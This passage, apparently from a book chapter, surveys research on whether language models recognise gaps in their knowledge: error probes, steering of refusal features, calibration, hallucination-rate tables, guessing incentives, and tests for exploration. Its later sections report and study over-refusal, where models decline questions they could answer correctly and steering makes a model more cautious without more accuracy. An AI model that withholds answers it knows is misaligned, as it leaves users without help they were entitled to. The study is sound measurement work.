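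Many probes do much better than guessing, but this may only mean that they detect hard questions. If a model's training text ends in 2024, for example, a probe could predict many of its mistakes by detecting "2025" in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) checked for this with 784 questions. Some were about events after the model's training, others about obscure older facts that the training text probably contained, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (Rod Steiger did, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.) The probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than classifiers that used only the question and labels for its subject and expected difficulty. On the obscure questions, the probe was slightly less accurate than those classifiers.

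Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, gave a different result. On two other sets of questions, its probe beat the same kind of classifier by 21 to 25 points, and the probe kept most of that advantage when Kazei trained it on one set and tested it on another. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on the other models describe no such training. That may be why Llama's signal is stronger, though nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without this step.

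Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove misleading clues in another way, by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and training a probe to detect whether the word fitted the answer. Right and wrong answers were followed by each word equally often, so a clue such as the answer's length could not help by itself. But a probe can combine the clue with the added word, because if long answers are usually wrong, a long answer followed by "True" is usually a mismatch. Their best evidence is therefore that the probes still worked on unfamiliar sets of questions. After training only on trivia, the probes for three small models had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set and 0.57 to 0.68 on another.

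Other probes have done worse on new subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, built error detectors for five models from small groups of neurons. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. The subjects were also different tasks, including trivia questions, judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, so the drop may partly reflect the change of task. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss, of 5 to 16 percentage points, between sets of ordinary questions. According to *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), a probe trained only on code could detect some false statements in ordinary text.

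A probe may also add little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activity to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. The gains were smallest on a task where the output information alone was nearly enough.

These results show that internal activity carries some information about mistakes, but often less than one might infer from a single high score. Anyone using a probe to monitor a system should test the probe on the questions that system will receive.

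### Switching the features for known and unknown names

A probe can predict mistakes from activity that has no influence on the answer. Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether the model uses it. This method, called steering, works best when they can first separate the signal from everything else the model is processing.

Sparse autoencoders help with this. A single number in a model's activity rarely stands for one recognisable thing, so the autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, rewrites the activity x as a sum of fixed patterns d₁, d₂ and so on:

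x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Each pattern is a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately but penalises it for every feature it uses, so only a few features are active at once, and people can often tell what they respond to. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of one pattern to the activity, replacing x with x + αd, and see how the output changes.

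Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models:

1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.
2. They recorded which features were active at the end of each name.
3. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. A feature active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85.
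4. They chose the features that scored well on all four kinds of name.

One of the chosen features was active for known names such as "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a hundred questions about unknown names, and it declined some of them. When they boosted the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer with the known-name feature boosted.

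The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. Some later parts of the model normally use the activity at a name to retrieve facts about the person or thing named. Boosting the unknown-name feature made these parts attend less to the name, even when the name was a known one.

These boosts were about twice as large as the model's normal activity, so they don't show what the feature does at its usual strength. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence of that by altering the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name pattern. The model then declined to answer far less often, which suggests that the feature contributes to refusals in normal use. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

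### Declining by default

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds also traced how it declines to answer. When they ran it as a plain text predictor and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar to the model, but a sport is the most likely way to complete the sentence. When they asked which sport he plays, as a chatbot user would, its reply was an apology that it could not find a record of him.

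The researchers found a group of features that lead Claude to say it can't answer. These seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. If Claude recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, the features for known names suppress the default ones and Claude answers. Claude doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the default features stay active and it declines to answer.

Steering mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers boosted the known-name features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the effects required very strong steering. The researchers concluded that they had found only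 part of the mechanism.

The same mechanism can explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. His name weakly activated the known-name features, which was apparently enough to weaken Claude's tendency to decline even though it couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined. It declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

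### Confidence and the decision to answer

Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on its confidence in a particular answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. The less confident GPT-4o had been in its first answer, the more likely it was to abstain the second time. Its confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

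To test for cause and effect, they steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took its average activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and subtracted its average activity on 25 where the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly. They then added a small multiple of this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. It abstained on 66.5 per cent of them with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

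This is a large effect from small changes, but it may not come from confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, the fifth option. The pattern they added may therefore partly push the model directly towards or away from that option. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a shift of confidence between answering and abstaining. But their measure of that shift includes the probability of choosing to abstain, so it can't separate the two explanations. The GPT-4o results help because they used confidence measured before the model could abstain.

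The steered model was also not very good at choosing which questions to decline. When pushed towards low confidence, it answered 33.5 per cent of the questions and got 59.2 per cent of those right. When pushed towards high confidence, it answered 93 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of those right. That is about 60 more answers per hundred questions, of which about 30 were correct, so the questions it had declined were only a little harder for it than the ones it had answered.

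In a smaller model, a similar signal may affect little more than the wording of a reply. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of Kazei's questions, all about events after its training. It declined none of the obscure older questions, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Steering made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its internal activity, worked just as well. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers and left the correct answers intact.

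### Familiar subjects and wrong facts

Claude's mistake about Karpathy seems to be an example of a common problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal activity mostly shows whether it is recalling something about a subject, not whether the result is true. For example, a model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago, which helps it answer a question about where he studied but can also lead it to say he was born there.

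They tested two models on about 12,000 factual questions. To find out how much an answer depended on the subject, they blocked information about the subject's name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the output changed. They classed a wrong answer as based on an association with the subject if the output changed a lot, and as unconnected to the subject if it changed little.

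In the Llama model, existing error detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for the unconnected mistakes, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for those based on associations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarly, a model trained to decline questions declined 82 per cent of those that had produced unconnected mistakes, but only 33 per cent of those where it had relied on a false association.

The hard-to-detect mistakes were also most common for popular subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 52 per cent of Llama's answers were correct and 14 per cent were wrong because of an association. Among the least popular, 5 per cent were correct, 1 per cent were wrong because of an association, and nearly all the rest were unconnected mistakes. A detector may therefore score well on obscure names but miss many of the errors users get when they ask about famous people.

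Not every mistake comes from a knowledge gap. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that for many wrong answers, the start of the right answer was detectable in the model's middle layers, but a competing word had more support by the final layer. When they raised the right word's support to its usual level in successful answers, most of the models they studied produced that word in the majority of failed cases. Most of the complete answers were still wrong, so the models did not necessarily have the whole fact. A signal that predicts mistakes can therefore also flag cases where the model has at least part of the information it needs.

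### Surprise without expressed doubt

Critics who deny that models monitor themselves can point to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026). In it, Chen, Lian and colleagues trained a model with 318 million weights from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, and gave it no further training in how to answer users. They then measured how well it predicted the words in descriptions of real events, invented events, and real events with an invented detail added. For example, one description correctly said that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination in 1057, but added the invented detail that he presented the art of flying.

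A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. The full descriptions of the real events hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model had learned more than exact sentences.

Yet the model did not express more doubt about unfamiliar subjects. It used phrases of doubt in 8.3 per cent of its replies to familiar prompts and 3.5 per cent of those to unfamiliar ones. This difference is only suggestive, because the figures come from seven stages of a single training run. The model had apparently learned a convention of classical texts, in which a speaker often says "This foolish minister does not know" and then gives a confident answer. Chen and colleagues also tested seven existing English and Japanese models. Six of the eight models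 distinguished real from invented history by perplexity, but none expressed doubt in a way that matched this distinction.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that these models' words of doubt don't reflect an internal signal. But none of the eight had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the Gemma experiments, the autoencoder came from the version without that training, and its features still controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training connects an existing signal to refusing. Perplexity is more like the student's pencil-tapping, because researchers can measure it whether or not the model uses it.

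### Recognising a name without introspection

Even a signal that makes a model decline to answer does not show that the model has examined its own knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that Claude's mechanism for recognising names seems to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about them. Claude can therefore sort names into known and unknown without checking what it can recall. Similarly, a librarian might hear a famous author's name and say "We should have that" without looking at the catalogue. She would usually be right, but she would sometimes send people to look for books the library doesn't own.

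Lindsey sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different description. The model must not infer the description from its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and not simply turn the state into words.

To test this, Lindsey added patterns for particular concepts to the activity of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. In one case, the pattern came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported noticing something related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and the other models did worse. The experiment doesn't directly demonstrate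 the last requirement, that the model represents being in the state. It also tests whether a model can notice something researchers have added, not whether it can notice that a fact is missing.

A gap representation does not have to meet this standard. Claude's name-recognition features count as a rough gap representation, because knowing a name and knowing a fact about the person usually go together.

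### Representing what is missing

The features for unknown names give little information about what a model doesn't know. The same feature can be active for an unknown film, city or basketball player, and for a question about the player's team or date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues chose features that worked for all four kinds of name, so they could have missed more specific ones.

A medical example from the Anthropic researchers comes closer. They described a woman who had developed a severe headache at the gym, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom it would ask about. Claude chose neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain were active inside the model and made this answer more likely. Claude had represented a possible diagnosis that the description never mentioned, and this influenced which missing fact it asked for.

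But the question already included permission to ask for more information, and the missing fact was about the patient, not about medicine. In another case, Claude asked about chest pain, which would have helped distinguish between two heart conditions. The researchers could not tell whether it had compared the two or simply named a common symptom. These cases suggest that a model can represent a useful missing detail when someone asks for one, but they don't show that it notices such gaps on its own.

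Some language models have an internal state that tracks their knowledge of names and affects their answers. This is enough to reject the claim that language models "lack metacognition entirely", if that means they have no such state. The third premise of the argument from gaps is also false if it denies that such a state exists, but it is much harder to reject if it means that models cannot tell which facts they lack about a subject they recognise. None of these experiments shows that models can tell this, and the mistakes about Obama and Karpathy are what one would expect if they cannot. Most of the experiments used small models, however, and even the Claude models were older than those in common use by December 2026, so newer systems may do better.

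Nearly all the evidence also concerns isolated facts, but understanding, as discussed earlier, requires a system to recognise where the principles it uses stop applying. Recognising names helps little with this. In the example of the overloaded spring, the word "spring" is just as familiar in a question about 500 kilograms as in one about five, so a signal that tracked only familiarity would not show that the simple rule no longer holds.

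## Measuring how often a model admits that it does not know

People can test a commercial model without examining or changing the activity inside it, which most users can't do. They can ask it questions with known answers, count how often it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer, and ask it to state its confidence.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

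Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 40 of its answers, and 36 of those are right. It is 60 per cent confident in the other 60, and 36 of those are right. Both shares match the stated confidence, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If only 30 of the 60 had been right, the share would have been 50 per cent, which is 10 points below the stated confidence. Researchers often average such gaps, weighted by the number of answers, to get the expected calibration error. In this second case it would be 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

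Good calibration does not always help a user. The perfectly calibrated model got 72 answers right in all. If it had given 72 per cent confidence for every answer, it would still have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. AUROC, which the previous section used for probes, can also measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model with two levels of confidence has an AUROC of 0.68, while one with the same confidence in every answer would have 0.5.

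### Training a model to predict what it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Models trained further to be helpful seemed badly calibrated at first, but using a single rule to make all their probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three tests.

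The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before they gave one:

1. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. If 20 of the answers were right, they made 20 training examples that paired the question with "I know" and 10 that paired it with "I don't know".
3. They gave the model an extra output for the probability that it knows the answer, and trained it on these examples.
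4. They tested this output on new questions.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. With the same trivia-only training, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing computer code, 0.624 for school maths problems and 0.606 for completing stories. Calibration on these other tasks was often poor, and the model's predictions were usually too low. Adding arithmetic, code and stories to the training raised the AUROC on those tasks to at least 0.85. It also raised the AUROC for school maths to 0.752, although the training still included no school maths problems.

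Like the probes, this output might only detect hard questions. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge.

### Accuracy, abstention and the hallucination rate

On a test where each question has one right answer, accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. Models can differ greatly in how often they decline, and a ranking by accuracy does not show this difference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent of the questions and o4-mini declined 1 per cent.

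Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

This rate is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines. It differs from the chance that an answer is wrong. A model that answers 100 questions and gets one wrong has a rate of 100 per cent, because it did not decline the one question it missed. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

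A model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h gets a share h(1 – a) of all questions wrong. If no answers are partly right, the share of its answers that are wrong is h(1 – a) ÷ (a + h(1 – a)). A user needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate to work out how often to expect a wrong answer.

### Why models guess

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

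"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some false answers to pretraining. A model can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have learned it from the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained is expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that do not appear at all.

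Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" on average whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays at random will get only about three right, but it will still outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

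They propose that wrong answers should cost t/(1 – t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p – (1 – p) × t/(1 – t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right gains 0.8 – 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2 points, because 0.7 – 0.3 × 3 = –0.2. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and declining score the same.

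An examiner can ask the same questions with different confidence thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model should decline more often and be right more often when it does answer. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. One advantage of testing it is that the model never has to state a probability.

### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score on most tests, but they do not prove that models guess for this reason. They report no experiment in which a model guessed less after developers changed the scoring. Companies compete on many of the same tests, yet their models differ widely in how often they guess, so developers' other choices must matter too.

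The threshold rule also works only if a model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model that falsely associates Obama's birth with Chicago may assign 95 per cent confidence to that answer, and would then give it even with a threshold of 0.9. The proposed scoring would discourage low-confidence guesses, but it would not prevent confident mistakes.

Other mistakes have little to do with missing facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model poorly suited to the task. Declining would have been better than giving a wrong count, but R1's method made declining unnecessary.

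The paper acknowledges several limits. Its analysis treats all errors as equal, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout. It also leaves out questions whose meaning is unclear, and ways of showing doubt other than declining, such as giving a less specific answer. A model that can search the web still gains by guessing when the search fails.

They also do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer only the questions in its database and those it could solve with a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Like the database of medicines described earlier, it would understand very little.

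### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The AA-Omniscience test adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for declining. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, this is a confidence threshold of 0.5. Most tests instead reward guessing, according to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones.

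Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* covers Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
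| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4 per cent at medium effort, so a rate measured at one setting may not apply to the same model at another.

To see what these rates could mean for a user, suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 600 right and has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, while B gets 550 right and has a rate of 4 per cent.

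| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 550 |
| Wrong | 236 | 18 |
| Declined | 164 | 432 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

A ranks first on accuracy, but it gives 50 more right answers than B and 218 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz might choose A, but a pharmacist should choose B.

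A model can have a high hallucination rate even when few of its answers are wrong. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test (79 per cent) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have got about 12 per cent of the questions wrong. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, though only about 13 per cent of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave were wrong.

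Knowing more does not necessarily make a model more likely to admit that it does not know an answer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57 per cent, but a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. Of the 43 questions in every 100 that it did not get right, it answered about 37 wrongly and declined about six. A model can also become more likely to decline without learning much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with only a modest gain in accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent is not directly comparable with these figures, because the questions had changed.

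Very small models can have low rates too. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 per cent, and on an earlier version of the test Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for the equally small MiniCPM5-1B. Neither would be a good choice for questions that require knowledge of law or medicine.

Developers now have some incentive to lower the rate. In the October version of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5 per cent of the weight to avoiding hallucination on this test and 10 per cent to accuracy on the same questions.

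### A test of epistemic honesty

AA-Omniscience asks about facts that some models know and others do not. In September 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, published a test called EHQ-3000, made up mostly of questions that the models should be unable to answer. It has 750 questions of each of these kinds:

- questions about people, places, theories and other things that the researchers made up
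- questions about events after the end of the model's training data
- questions about real but very obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer.

They tested 14 models without web search or step-by-step reasoning, and gave each one a score with three parts. Restraint is the share of questions that the model declined or answered with a qualification. Avoidance of falsehood is the share that it did not answer with an unqualified false statement. The last part is one minus the expected calibration error on its unqualified answers. The total is

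0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of falsehood + 0.25 × calibration.

Totals ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models that held back more often were not always better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back on 86 per cent of the questions but scored only 0.58 for calibration, while GPT-5.4-mini held back on just 28 per cent and scored 0.63. A user would see many more false statements from GPT-5.4-mini than from Claude 4.5 Haiku, but could rely a little more on its stated confidence to decide which statements to check.

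A model that detects one kind of gap may miss another. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on the invented subjects but first on the documents with missing answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the invented subjects and eleventh on the documents. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its contracts should test the model on contracts with missing information rather than rely on its score on invented subjects.

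The scoring also has a flaw. Leaving calibration aside, declining a question earns 0.75 points, because it counts towards both restraint and avoidance of falsehood, while an unqualified right answer earns only 0.45. A model that is certain of an obscure fact would therefore score better by declining to answer. This matters because the models gave unqualified right answers to 23.6 per cent of the questions about obscure facts.

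The software that classified the replies also made mistakes. Two people checked 560 replies by hand and found that the models had held back more often than the software's labels showed, by about 14 percentage points on average. The ranking of the models changed much less, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating exactly how often one will hold back.

### Thinking longer about unknown facts

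In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (November 2026), Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues examined whether thinking for longer helps language models remember facts they are unsure of, as it sometimes does for people. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, wrote a question about each in Arabic and in English, and had five models answer every question eight times. They counted a fact as known to a model if at least three-quarters of the model's answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than a quarter were. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown.

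Of the three models that reasoned before answering, two reasoned for about twice as long on facts they did not know as on facts they knew. In Arabic, Google's Gemma 4 12B used an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens on unknown facts and 561 on known ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used 412 and 210. The third model, Qwen3.6, used about the same number on both.

At least 98.8 per cent of the reasoning tokens that models produced on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. The definition guarantees much of this, because a fact counts as unknown only if most of the answers are wrong. An experiment with gpt-oss-120B gives clearer evidence. Raising its effort setting from low to high increased its reasoning about twentyfold, but the share of Arabic facts it knew rose only from 11.5 to 16.1 per cent. This comparison is also rough, because nearly half of the high-effort attempts reached the length limit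 before the model finished reasoning.

In two of these models, longer reasoning is therefore a sign that the model does not know the answer, but they seldom declined to answer even then. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 12B declined 0.3 per cent of the Arabic questions and got 87.8 per cent wrong.

For any two models from different families, 75 to 91 per cent of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both. Some overlap is inevitable when each model does not know most of the facts, but this was more than chance would produce. Asking a second model is therefore unlikely to help much with an obscure fact. A model could also predict most of what it does not know by recognising facts that few models know, so the overlap supports the doubt about whether models that predict their own ignorance know anything about themselves.

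### Knowledge of gaps or general caution

A low hallucination rate may mean that a model recognises what it does not know, or only that it declines many questions. A model that is cautious in general will also decline questions it could have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal.

In the invented case, about 97 per cent of the answers B gave were right. If B had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 97 per cent of those correctly too, which would mean it knew nearly everything on the test. On a test as hard as AA-Omniscience, where the best model gets 79 per cent right, it is much more likely that B declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong. Low accuracy and few errors in a very small model are not evidence of this, because the model may decline almost everything.

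But B could still be too cautious. To find out, an examiner can ask the 432 declined questions again and tell B to give its best guess. If B gets only 40 right, it declined 7 per cent of the questions it could answer and 96 per cent of those it could not, which is very good judgement. If it gets 300 right, it declined 35 per cent of the questions it could answer and 88 per cent of those it could not. It would still be fairly good at telling them apart, but it would be withholding a lot of useful knowledge. Its hallucination rate is 4 per cent in both cases. The examiner should ask each question several times, as Kadavath and colleagues did, because a single guess may be right by luck.

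By this standard, steering mostly made Gemma 3 27B more cautious in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, because the model declined far more questions but was only slightly more accurate on those it still answered.

Another way to detect over-refusal is to pair each unanswerable question with an almost identical answerable one. Şenol and colleagues did this for some of their documents by putting the missing answer back. The models declined to answer in 96.6 per cent of cases when the answer was missing and answered correctly in 99.2 per cent when it was there. They did both in 95.8 per cent of the pairs, so general caution can't explain why they declined. But this was an easy test, because the models only had to check whether the document contained the answer. The researchers did not run this check for invented subjects, later events or obscure facts, where a model has to judge its own knowledge.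 Such a check could pair each made-up scientist with a real one whom the model is known to recognise.

A model's caution can also depend on the language of the question. In the study by Aijaz and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt about 51.5 per cent of the facts it did not know when the questions were in Arabic, but only 5.0 per cent when they were in English. All five models expressed doubt more often in Arabic. The questions covered the same facts in both languages, so what the model knows can't easily explain such a large difference. A hospital that tests a model in one of these languages and then offers it to patients who speak the other could find that it declines to answer far more often, or far less often, than the test suggested.

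## Testing whether a system explores to find out what it does not know

A system that declines to answer avoids giving the user a false statement, but it still lacks the knowledge. According to the second premise of the argument from gaps, a system that understands a subject must also look for what it does not know.

### Acting on the world and reading about it

Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston give the main case for this premise in *Generating meaning*. They accept that brains, like generative AI, seem to work by predicting what comes next. But an animal has to predict the effects of its own movements, and it can move to check its predictions. A toddler who thinks a box is empty can shake it to find out. During pretraining, a language model only receives text that people wrote, so it can't act to test its predictions.

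Acting helps because it separates causes from things that merely happen together. Someone who only watches a barometer sees the needle fall before storms and might think the needle causes them. Pushing the needle down by hand on a fine day would show that it doesn't. If understanding means grasping what depends on what, as Grimm thinks, an experiment like this is a direct way to get it.

A system can also learn about the world without acting on it. A model can read that moving a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather, because people have written down the results of their experiments. Astronomers worked out the orbits of the planets without moving any of them, and Othello-GPT built a representation of the board from lists of moves alone. Pezzulo and colleagues have a better case when no book covers the gap, because someone who can act can choose a test that settles their own doubt,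 even if no author thought of the question.

### How active inference values information

Active inference, a theory that Friston developed, describes how living things choose such tests. In a simplified form, an animal chooses the action with the highest value, where

value = expected preference for the result + expected information gain.

Information gain is the amount of uncertainty the action is expected to remove, measured in bits. Finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true removes one bit. The theory puts preferences on the same scale by giving each result a probability, with higher probabilities for results the animal prefers, and taking the logarithm of that probability.

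Suppose an animal has two levers. It knows that lever A always delivers a piece of apple. Lever B either always delivers one or never does, and the animal considers these equally likely. A piece of apple scores 0, and getting nothing scores –1.5.

| | Lever A | Lever B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected preference | 0 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (–1.5) = –0.75 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 0 | 0.25 |

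The animal presses lever B. It learns how the lever works from one press, so the information gain from a second press is zero and the animal has no further reason to prefer B. If it were hungrier, so that getting nothing scored –3, lever B's value would be –1.5 + 1 = –0.5, and the animal would press A.

Lever B can never give the animal more food than lever A, so an animal that valued information only as a means to food would have no reason to press B. Active inference, however, gives information a value of its own. A weakness of this theory is that it can explain either choice if we pick suitable numbers for the preferences, so it makes a testable prediction only when researchers can measure those preferences separately.

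Training a model to predict the next word does not reward it for seeking information. The model could still seek information when a task requires it, just as an animal that cared only about food would try lever B if lever A broke. Only experiments can show whether models do this.

### Children and new tools

Alison Gopnik, who ran the experiments with blocks and a music machine described earlier, compared children with language models in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), written with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Only the teapot would help, although people associate rulers with compasses. In another question, participants had to choose the object that goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

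| | Chose the associated object | Chose the useful object |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |

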